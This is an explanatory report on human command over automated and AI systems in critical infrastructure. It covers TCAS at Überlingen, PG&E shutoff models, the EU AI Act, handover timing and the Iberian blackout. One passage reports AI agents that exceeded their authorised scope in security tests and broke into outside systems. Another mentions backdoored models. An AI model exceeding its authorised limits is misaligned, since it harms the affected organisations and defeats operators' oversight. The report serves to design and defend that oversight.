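A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, an automatic collision warning system. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At that altitude, it alerts the crew to traffic when 48 seconds remain and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

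In Zurich, one controller was handling the whole airspace while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his screen. He kept having to turn to a second radar screen to deal with a late arrival at a nearby airport. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own display and tried three times to phone Zurich.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
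|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller misses the call |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS warning and also descended.

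Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found that the controller's instruction and TCAS would each have prevented the collision on its own. The controller had acted too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft, but if TCAS had not reacted, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it. The crews would also have avoided the collision if both had obeyed TCAS.

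The rule that a person always prevails could not have prevented the collision. The Tupolev's crew was following it, and their manual supported them, since it called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one. The Boeing's crew could have followed the same rule and still collided, because their only instruction came from TCAS. A human order is safe to act on only if it reaches everyone whose movements depend on it, and the controller did not know that TCAS had issued instructions to either crew.

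The BFU counted the rules among the causes because international regulations, the manufacturer's guide and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradicted one another. Each crew followed the procedures it had learned.

The collision is a counterexample to the claim that a person's decision should always override a machine's. It doesn't show that a trained AI model should be allowed to overrule people, because TCAS is conventional automation that does one narrow task using fixed thresholds.

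### Why the collision warning now comes first

Aviation authorities settled the conflict in favour of the warning. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires the pilot to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, "even if this conflicts with an air traffic control (ATC) instruction". *ACAS*, a guide for air traffic controllers, quotes an international procedure that also puts the TCAS instruction first.

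The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of the current European rule, also restricts the controller. A controller who hears that a crew is following a warning must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the crew is back on its cleared route or has accepted a new one. Nobody had decided in advance who was in charge during those 36 seconds at Überlingen.

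One reason to trust a TCAS warning is the quality of its data. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot who looks out of the window may also pick out the wrong aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that crews may read their manuals as permission to ignore a warning because of what they see, and confirms that they must respond in clear weather too. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but observed that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

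The pilot has limited power to depart from the rule. A crew need not follow a warning if doing so would endanger the aircraft, but must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because the other crew is relying on the coordinated plan. FlightGlobal reports advice that a crew at its maximum altitude that hears "climb" should climb at least a little and never descend. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command also remains responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision".

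People exercised command here years beforehand, when they decided that the machine's order would prevail for about half a minute and when it wouldn't. The arrangement suits collision warnings because everyone involved wants the same outcome, the machine has better data than the people, and there is no time for discussion. It also depends on accurate instruments, since a crew that obeys a warning based on a false altitude could fly into danger.

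A protective relay in a power grid resembles TCAS in these respects, and few people would want an operator to overrule it. An AI system that chooses which of two districts loses power is different, because the residents of each want opposite outcomes and the system may lack the most important fact, such as where the patients have gone. When its order conflicts with a person's, it should therefore carry much less weight than an order from TCAS would.

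### California's preventive power shutoffs

California power companies use machine-learning models to inform preventive shutoffs, and a person decides whether to switch off lines before strong wind can make them start a wildfire. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's utilities regulator, ruled in 2012 that state law gives the companies this authority, according to its page *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*. They do not need the CPUC's approval for each shutoff.

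PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) covers a shutoff on 15 July 2026. PG&E supplies much of northern and central California. The company divides its territory into hexagons of 0.7 square kilometres and first checks whether the weather and vegetation in each one meet all the minimum conditions.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
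| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in small dead wood | Below 9% |
| Moisture in larger dead wood | Below 12% |
| Index of green vegetation | Below 0.36 |
| Modelled probability that a fire would become catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

Where a local power line might start a fire under these conditions, PG&E looks at the risk more closely. One machine-learning model estimates the probability that the weather will cause an outage, for example by bringing down a tree. PG&E built it from 17 years of weather data and about 650,000 past outages. A second model estimates the probability that such an outage would ignite a fire. The company multiplies the two:

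P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage)

It then combines the result with the probability that a fire would become catastrophic, and adjusts for known defects such as an overdue repair. A score above 6 counts towards a shutoff. The score must be on PG&E's own scale, because a product of probabilities can't exceed 1.

PG&E can also shut off power without a high score. It uses Technosylva's simulations of fire spread to account for rarer causes of fire, such as an animal touching a line. The thresholds for these simulations are flames longer than 10 feet and a spread of 0.375 miles per hour. Unrepaired equipment or dangerous trees can also count toward a shutoff.

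It is unclear how binding these thresholds are. In PG&E's flowchart, the company switches off power if any one of the risk criteria is met. In its written explanation, however, the company says it evaluates all the factors together and that no single threshold requires a shutoff. People exercise command mainly when they set the thresholds if the company follows the flowchart, but if it follows the written explanation, they also decide on the day whether to shut off power.

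#### Comparing a fire with a power cut

Shutting off power also hurts people. The regulator (CPUC, 2021) requires companies to balance that harm against the harm from fires that their equipment might start, and its president called a shutoff "a measure of last resort".

PG&E makes the comparison with a second tool, which calculates a ratio for each circuit:

harm from a wildfire ÷ harm from the shutoff

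A ratio above 1 supports switching off the power. For the fire, the tool takes the largest number of people and buildings affected in the simulations and converts them into deaths and dollars. For the shutoff, it multiplies the number of customers by the minutes they would spend without power, then estimates deaths using records of earlier shutoffs and large blackouts, including New York's in 2003. It adds a cost per customer and gives extra weight to customers at greater risk, such as those who depend on medical equipment.

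That extra weight works like *w*ᵢ in the load-shedding formula. PG&E also scales up very large disasters more than proportionally, so that a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a likely but minor harm. Both the weight and the scaling are ethical choices, which the company made within a framework that the regulator and California's power companies worked out in public proceedings. That is a better way to make them than relying on a default setting in a supplier's software.

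The inputs PG&E lists for this ratio describe the consequences of a fire but not the probability that the line would start one, although the company considers that probability when it first selects the circuits. If the ratio leaves out that probability, a result above 1 is weaker support for a shutoff than it appears. Suppose a fire would do 100 times as much harm as the shutoff, but the chance of a fire is 1 in 200. The ratio is 100, but the expected harm from the fire is half the harm from the shutoff.

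PG&E warns that its simulations cover only eight hours, so they can seriously understate a fire that would burn for days. The chief meteorologist on duty may therefore recommend a shutoff even if the ratio favours leaving the power on.

#### The decision on 15 July

PG&E's Meteorologist-in-Charge compares the models with federal forecasts, weather stations and reports from field observers, then summarises them for the Officer-in-Charge, the executive who decides whether to shut off power. Twelve hours before a planned shutoff, the team shifts from forecasts to live observations.

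Wind from the sea is normally too moist to meet the minimum conditions, but in July high pressure inland had suppressed the damp layer of sea air. Until 13 July, PG&E's staff had worried mainly about dry thunderstorms. The forecasts then worsened quickly and reached the thresholds so late that the company missed the 48-to-72-hour window for warning emergency services and other public agencies. One National Weather Service office issued a formal fire warning, while two others mentioned elevated risk but decided against a warning.

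The ratio exceeded 1 for all 24 local circuits under consideration and for one of two high-voltage lines. The other line served no customers and had no fire data. At 12:30 p.m. PG&E decided to go ahead and cut off 5,186 customers in eight counties, including 151 registered as having medical needs. Sixteen customers had received no warning. The company kept about 22,800 others connected through measures such as rerouting power and using temporary generators. It restored all power within 24 hours after the dangerous weather ended.

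When crews inspected the lines, they found no damage and no branches caught in the wires. The shutoff may still have been the right decision, since PG&E had to rely on a forecast and gusts reached 55 mph near the affected areas, but the company can't show that it prevented a fire. The weather pattern was unusual for a shutoff, and people had little time to judge how far to trust the models. This makes the case a modest example of the situations that human-in-command is meant for.

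The officer in California holds more of the four powers than most people in an AI-assisted control room. No AI switches anything off, so the officer approves the action, can disregard the models and can depart from the company's own thresholds. But the officer cannot set aside the regulator's rules, which the CPUC (2021) tied to the companies' legal duty to protect public safety.

The regulator reviews the decision afterwards. For each circuit, PG&E must report the thresholds, the forecast and the actual weather. It must also explain why the benefit outweighed the harm and which alternatives it considered. After the 2019 shutoffs, the regulator ordered three companies to give up revenue from electricity they didn't sell during future shutoffs until they had improved how they weighed public harm, according to Lake County News' *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*. In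 November 2024, PG&E accepted penalties of about 1.75 million dollars over its 2021 shutoffs. A review can take three years and can't restore anyone's power, but it forces the company to write down its reasons in a form that others can check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

California's rules apply to shutoffs, whatever tools a company uses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI itself, and its strictest general duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its articles cover oversight of these systems while they are in use.

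Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They must also be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", to override its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The words "in any particular situation" also appear in the 2019 expert group's definition of human-in-command.

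Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a water company. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A water company needs a fallback to suspend the system safely.

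Together the articles ensure that people can stop the system, and they come close to requiring that somebody on duty be authorized to do so. They don't generally require a person to approve each action. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, though oversight may include built-in constraints that the system cannot override itself. The articles don't cover the power to depart from other rules, so an operator whom the Act entitles to override a load-shedding system must still obey the grid code and the company's emergency plan.

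#### Which systems are covered

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component fulfils a safety function, or endangers people's health and safety or property if it fails. According to the preamble, safety components of infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them.

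Read literally, the Act's preamble excludes an AI system from being a safety component if the infrastructure needs it to function. An alarm that monitors the pressure in a water main plainly qualifies, because water would flow without it. But an AI system that continuously balanced supply and demand might be so central to the grid that the grid couldn't run without it. On this reading, the more a company depended on such a system, the weaker the case for calling it a safety component. The Act's definition supports calling it one, because its failure would endanger people, and a preamble can guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles.

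The table applies the 2024 text to several examples. Only the first and the fifth follow directly from the preamble, and a court or regulator could judge the others differently.

| AI system | High-risk as a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors water pressure | Yes | The preamble gives it as an example |
| Sheds load to prevent a grid collapse | Probably | A failure could endanger many people |
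| Recommends remedies for overloaded lines | Unclear | Operators decide, but bad advice could contribute to a failure |
| Forecasts electricity prices | Probably not | A wrong forecast mainly costs money |
| Only detects cyberattacks | No | The preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Reschedules trains or divides airspace | Not under this heading | The list includes road traffic but not rail or aviation |

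Rail and aviation have their own EU safety laws, and where AI is part of a product covered by those laws, most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers water supply but not waste water, which the EU counts as a separate critical sector. Even a listed system can avoid the high-risk classification if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task.

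Much can depend on how fire models like those in California are classified. If a European grid company used similar models, it could argue that they only inform an officer. A regulator could reply that an error in them might start a fire or leave people on ventilators without power. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because the officer cannot independently reproduce millions of fire simulations.

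These oversight duties are not yet binding. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally exempts systems already in use before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A company that installs a load-shedding system in 2027 might therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 for years.

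### The guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies is firmer on approval than the AI Act. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger a person's involvement.

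"Limit" can't mean "forbid", since the same document lists small models inside controllers that balance load faster than anyone could approve each action. For those, the more useful advice is that companies should set thresholds at which a process returns to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's performance falls below a safe level. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and the company's existing incident plans should cover this.

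The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to it. An AI that can only read exported data can't open a breaker, though it can still give bad advice. This protects the operator's power to approve actions better than a written instruction to wait for approval, because it works even if the AI doesn't follow instructions. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell whose command moved a valve.

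The document states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means preventing physical harm from equipment. The agencies ask companies to define roles clearly but let them decide which humans are responsible. If an engineer sets the reversion threshold, an operator can trigger reversion early, and only a director can restart the AI, then three people each hold part of the final authority, and they need to know this before an emergency.

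The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies only "encourage" infrastructure companies to follow it. Technical specifications such as ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the control of AI systems, are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. An American grid company could ignore all of this advice without breaking a rule, but it would still have to meet NERC's standards, including the requirement for load shedding that its operators control.

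## Limits, time and the handover from AI to people

An operator with the authority to take over from an AI system must also receive control while there is still time to act. Her authority to stop the software is of little use if she first learns of an overloaded power line a minute before it disconnects.

### How control passes to a person

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary technical specification, provides terms for describing a handover. A controller is an authorised person or another agent outside the AI system that can intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, the system must show its state to the controller (observability) and accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A working stop button is therefore not enough if the operator cannot see the system's state.

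Controllers act through control points, such as physical switches or software functions. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer changes nothing on the grid, because the new controller has not yet given a command.

For the overloaded line between the windy coast and the city, a handover could have six steps:

1. **Trigger:** The current passes a threshold that engineers chose in advance.
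2. **Alert:** The software notifies a named operator, then a colleague if she doesn't respond.
3. **Briefing:** She learns what has happened, what the AI has already done, which remedies remain and when each one expires.
4. **Acceptance:** She confirms that she is taking control, and the AI releases the breakers and stops sending orders to power stations.
5. **Action:** She orders a remedy herself or gives the AI new limits.
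6. **Return to normal:** An authorised person gives control back after checking that the AI's data matches the grid again.

The AI should hand over control only when the operator confirms that she accepts it, and should then stop sending commands. Otherwise there could be a gap when nobody is in control, or a period when both send commands. The operator can also take over only part of the system. She could control the breakers near a faulty sensor and leave the AI in charge of batteries elsewhere, as long as she knows that its actions may still affect her part of the grid.

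A handover can also interrupt a job halfway. Suppose the AI is moving a district's supply from one line to another, which takes three switching steps. If it releases control after the second, the district may be connected to neither line. ISO/IEC defines an atomic operation as one guaranteed to happen completely or not at all. Treating the three steps as an atomic operation would make the software finish or reverse them before it releases control.

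During the transfer, the operator may not know whether the AI's last command took effect, and the software may have no confirmation that she received the alert. ISO/IEC classes uncertain states as unsafe, so a system should not carry on as usual merely because nobody has proved a fault. The most serious case is an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions, for instance because communications have failed. The operator then needs a way to reach the equipment without going through the AI.

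Companies can verify controllability by rehearsing the handover. ISO/IEC provides for functional tests, which check whether a system does what it should, and non-functional tests, which usually measure qualities such as speed. In a control room, functional tests would check whether the operator gains control of the breakers, and non-functional tests would measure how long the handover takes. If operators understand a new overload in five minutes on average but one in ten needs eight, the company should allow eight minutes.

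The specification leaves open who should be in charge. The controller could be a second computer, so a system can be controllable in this sense without a person in command.

### The last time to decide

The last time to decide is the deadline minus the action's lead time, the time the action needs to take effect. In this invented example, protective equipment will disconnect the line at 15:20 unless its load falls, and redispatch takes 12 minutes to relieve it:

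last time to decide = 15:20 − 12 minutes = 15:08

The operator also needs time to understand the situation before she decides. If this takes 8 minutes, the latest handover is earlier:

latest handover = 15:08 − 8 minutes = 15:00

Now suppose the alert arrives at 15:02. If the operator takes her full eight minutes, she will order redispatch at 15:10 and the relief will come at 15:22, two minutes after the line has disconnected. She still has other choices, the battery and load shedding, whose lead times are also invented.

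| Choice | Last time to decide | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI's redispatch plan after six minutes | 15:08 | May save the line, but she has not fully checked the plan |
| Discharge a battery near the city, which takes 2 minutes | 15:18 | Relieves the line until the battery runs low |
| Shed load, which takes 3 minutes | 15:17 | Saves the line, but some customers lose power |
| Let the line disconnect | – | Acceptable only if the neighbouring lines can carry its power |

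The battery may be the best choice because it gives the operator more time. If it postpones the disconnection by ten minutes, to 15:30, the deadline for deciding on redispatch moves to 15:18. The operator can then take her full eight minutes and still have eight left.

She could also start the redispatch at 15:02 and keep studying the problem while the power stations adjust. If the redispatch proves unnecessary, she can cancel it, and the company loses some money. Load shedding is less suitable for an early start because restoring power later doesn't undo the harm to someone whose ventilator stopped.

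According to Mussi and colleagues, grid operators plan preventive actions when they can foresee a problem, when the lead time is critical or when the risk is high. They rely on real-time remedial actions when fast ones are available. A late handover rules out slow actions first, so a company that expects people to take over at short notice should keep some fast ones in reserve.

The deadline may be uncertain, because the line heats faster on a still day than on a windy one. If the line could disconnect between 15:15 and 15:25, a cautious company would count back from 15:15 and hand over by 14:55. It would also hand over some problems that would have resolved themselves.

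Someone must also decide in advance what happens if no operator accepts control. The company could allow the AI to start the redispatch by itself at 15:08 but never to shed load. By setting that default, the company would exercise command in advance, without knowing what would be happening that afternoon.

### Four ways to trigger a handover

A handover by 15:00 requires a trigger that acts early enough. The main kinds detect different problems.

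| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Measured current passes 95% of the line's limit | Works whatever the cause | May come late, and depends on the sensor |
| The model's own uncertainty | Its confidence falls below 90% | Can come before anything overheats | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Two forecasts of the current differ by more than 10% | Can reveal an error that neither model signals | Models trained on the same data may share the error |
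| Human call | A field crew reports a broken sensor | Brings in facts from outside the system | Depends on someone noticing and speaking up |

A physical limit is the most dependable of these, but a line might not pass 95% of its limit until 15:05. The company could instead set the escalation threshold in minutes, so that the alert sounds 20 minutes, plus a margin, before the forecast disconnection. This forecast also comes from a model, so the physical limit should remain as a backup.

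People can phone in to report problems that the system doesn't measure. In the earlier example of rotating power cuts, the phone company could have called about the failing masts, but this would have helped only if the person who answered had the authority to start a handover.

Sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. An AI system that makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and wrongly reports uncertainty in 1% of cases would raise almost three false alarms a day and more than 1,000 a year. If two new situations occur each year, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but could also suppress the two real ones.

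### Why AI may not recognise a new situation

A model's confidence is a calculated output, and training may not have taught the model to calculate it well for unfamiliar inputs. Take a simple model that sorts the state of a line into "normal" and "overloaded". It gives the two labels scores *a* and *b* and converts them into a probability:

P(normal) = exp(*a*) ÷ (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the model's score is 5 for "normal" and 0 for the other label, its confidence in "normal" is 99.3%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, even if the line has snapped and both labels are wrong. High confidence therefore means only that one label scored well above the other.

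A third label for "broken" would help with broken lines but not with faults that nobody listed. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a common type of neural network can make predictions with almost 100% confidence for inputs very far from its training data. A language model can write that it is unsure, but that statement comes from the same model that may have misunderstood the situation.

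Comparing several models is often better. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained groups of networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The groups' combined predictions were less confident about the letters than those of single networks. However, letters look different from digits, whereas a new problem in a grid may produce readings that all look ordinary. If a sensor is stuck at yesterday's value, every model that uses it may show no change.

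If the AI alone decides when to escalate, the error that leads to a bad action can also prevent the alert. People would then be in command only of the situations the AI flags as difficult, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Tampering creates the same problem. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model, which then appears to work normally until a particular signal activates the backdoor.

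A company needs at least one trigger that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Combining triggers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a trigger based on the model's uncertainty misses 20% of dangerous new situations and one based on a physical limit misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both triggers fail in only 2% of these situations (0.2 × 0.1). If the same faulty sensor feeds both, they could fail together in as many as 10%, in which case the pair would protect no better than the physical limit alone.

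### Seconds and hours in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors. Excessive voltage disconnected power stations, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

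| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid in two episodes, which operators in Spain and France dampen |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW begins to disconnect in several regions |
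| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese power stations start without outside power |
| 18:36 | Operators re-energise the first line between Spain and Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

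The first large disconnection and the loss of the lines to France were 24 seconds apart. Nobody could have received an alert, understood it and taken control in that time. An alert when the voltage started its rapid rise, less than a minute earlier, would also have come too late.

Operators had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electricity flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest had to be switched manually, and ENTSO-E's panel found there was not enough time to do this. If switching a reactor took only two minutes, operators had to decide by 12:30:57, before the rapid voltage rise had begun.

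People had been in command during the previous half hour, when they dealt with the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked but also raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some reactors while the voltage was low. These decisions were understandable, but they left the grid less prepared for the next problem.

Conventional automation also failed, although it worked as designed. Automatic load shedding protects a grid that has too little generation, but the threat this time was high voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. As at Three Mile Island, a simple rule was triggered automatically without a diagnosis, but this time the rule did not suit the problem.

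EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at the University of Cambridge, says the voltage rise was not unexpected. It blames the slow response partly on the manually operated reactors and partly on transformers that wait before adjusting voltage, to avoid unnecessary switching. It adds that only ten conventional power stations were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. ENTSO-E's panel describes the blackout as the first of its kind. Both can be right, since engineers may know that voltage can rise and still have no plan for a cascade of disconnections.

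Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. This supports faster automation but not AI specifically, because a conventional controller can switch a reactor at a preset voltage. None of the causes the panel identified involved AI, so the blackout isn't evidence of whether a trained model would have prevented it.

The restoration took more than fifteen hours and gave people far more room to decide. Some teams tried to start power stations without outside electricity, known as a black start, and build small separate grids around them. Others brought in power from France and Morocco. Attempts to build a grid from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. ENTSO-E (2025) also records failed attempts at the two Portuguese power stations before they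 started.

During these hours, people could decide when to abandon an attempt and when to join two small grids. They had to decide with poor information because voice communications failed at some power stations and distribution companies. Solar plants that operators couldn't control also made it harder to keep the small grids stable. Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand by seven in the morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Human-in-command has a realistic role in a recovery like this, but the successful restoration doesn't show that people would have done worse with AI support.

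### Whether AI stays within its limits

In Sharma and Pursiainen's definition of human-in-command, the AI operates only within the limits people set. This assumption about the system can fail even if the AI does nothing its designers would call disobedient.

An AI controller can exceed a limit on the grid even when its own calculations stay within it. Suppose a line's limit is 1,000 amperes and the controller predicts that a switching action will result in a current of 960. If the real current can be 5% higher than predicted, it could reach 1,008 amperes. To allow for this error, the controller would have to reject any action with a predicted current above about 952 amperes (1,000 ÷ 1.05). The error may exceed 5% in an unexpected situation, so a separate device should also check the measured current.

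General-purpose agents can also fail by taking actions that nobody authorised. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI published its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

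The disclosures show that developers can't assume an agent will respect a boundary just because someone intended it to. They don't indicate how often an infrastructure system would break its limits, because these agents were not running power grids and Anthropic's cases arose in tests that people had set up incorrectly.

The alternative is to enforce limits outside the AI. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which an organisation restricts an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. The system gets permission only for specific tasks, reaches other software through a controlled channel and needs human approval at certain points. People keep a way to reverse its actions. Sharma and Pursiainen cite the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers a related approach in which non-AI safety functions surround the equipment an AI system controls.

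In the city with rotating power cuts, the crisis director's limits could be instructions to the AI, or a separate program could enforce them. This program would compare every command with a list of hospital circuits, time each district's outage and block any command that broke a rule. The AI would have no access to the list or the program's settings. The company could go further and give the AI no means of operating the hospital breakers. The program should also alert an operator when it blocks a command, because a blocked command suggests that the AI has misunderstood the grid or its instructions.

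External enforcement works only for limits that people can express as a check. A program can easily enforce "no district loses power for more than two hours", but "treat the districts fairly" needs a definition first. Enforcing a limit that no longer makes sense can also be harmful. For example, the program would keep protecting an evacuated hospital until someone changed the list.

That change should be difficult for the AI and possible for an authorised person. Requiring two people to approve it would make it less likely that one exhausted director removes an important protection, but it would also take time. In the example of the overloaded line, if redispatch first needed a change to one of the AI's limits and approval took ten minutes, the latest time for the handover would move from 15:00 to 14:50.

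### Override and fallback

Mail & Guardian's opinion piece *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* distinguishes between a human override, which lets a person stop or overrule the machine, and an operational fallback, which lets the organisation keep doing its essential work afterwards. An operator may be able to switch off a redispatch tool in a second, but if only that tool has a current list of the available power stations, she cannot quickly do the redispatch herself. Staff may also have lost the skill to do it manually.

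A company doesn't always need to switch the AI off completely. The Mail & Guardian piece proposes reducing its authority in steps as people lose confidence in it:

| Condition | What the AI may still do |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | Analyse, recommend and carry out some low-risk actions |
| Data quality declines | Analyse and recommend, but not act |
| Uncertainty increases | Offer advice only |
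| Confidence falls further | Pass on the underlying information without interpreting it |
| The AI is unusable or untrusted | Nothing, as staff follow manual or alternative procedures |

The piece proposes this but reports no test of it. The approach also depends on recognising that the AI has become less reliable, which is the same difficulty as with triggers. Each step is also a small handover, and operators who don't know which level applies may wait for the AI to do something it is no longer allowed to do. A company might do better with two or three levels that everyone knows.

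Restoring the AI's authority also requires evidence. A repaired data feed doesn't prove that the model is reliable again, because the grid may have changed during the outage. The company could first have the AI recommend actions without carrying them out, and compare its recommendations with what the operators do. The company would then have some record of how the AI performs under the new conditions before giving it back control of the breakers.

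The failed black starts in Spain and Portugal show why a fallback needs testing. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years. It also recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. A fallback for an AI system needs the same independence, because a manual procedure may fail together with the AI if it relies on the AI's sensors or on a phone network that a blackout has disabled.

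Even a working fallback may provide a poorer service. Suppose that rotating power cuts keep 40 circuits off at any time, for two hours each. In an average hour, the company must disconnect 20 circuits and reconnect 20 others, a total of 40 operations. Software can do this easily. An operator who needs three minutes for each operation can manage only 20 an hour, so each circuit would stay off for four hours. To switch off the AI and still keep to the crisis director's two-hour limit, the company would need a second operator on the same shift.

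## Whether people can command in a crisis

In a crisis, there must be enough operators on shift, and they must notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and be willing to do it, possibly after years in which an AI system has handled most problems for them. Psychologists studied this difficulty long before control rooms had AI, and their findings seriously challenge human-in-command oversight.

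### Four conditions at three in the morning

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person needs four things to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can have more or less of each, and how much is enough depends on the job. They base this on arguments from philosophy, psychology and law, and did not test it in an experiment.

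Suppose a control-room supervisor notices something odd about the orders an AI system is sending to power stations. She has causal power if she can do something that would change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An unpleasant option still counts, so she has causal power even if the only remedy left is to disconnect a district. If the handover comes too late for any remedy to work, she has no causal power, regardless of her formal authority.

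People seem to sense when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones with AI support, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which is not the same as how well they oversaw the drones.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. The supervisor must know what the AI has already done and what would happen if she stopped it, though she doesn't need perfect knowledge. For an ethical choice, she also needs facts from outside the grid, such as where a hospital has moved its patients. These are harder to get in the middle of the night, when many of the people who know them are asleep.

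Self-control means that an operator can decide on an action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can undermine it, as can a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A night shift with reliable automation may involve both. A quick reaction can still be self-controlled, and Sterz and colleagues say this of a worker who instinctively hits a stop button to save a colleague.

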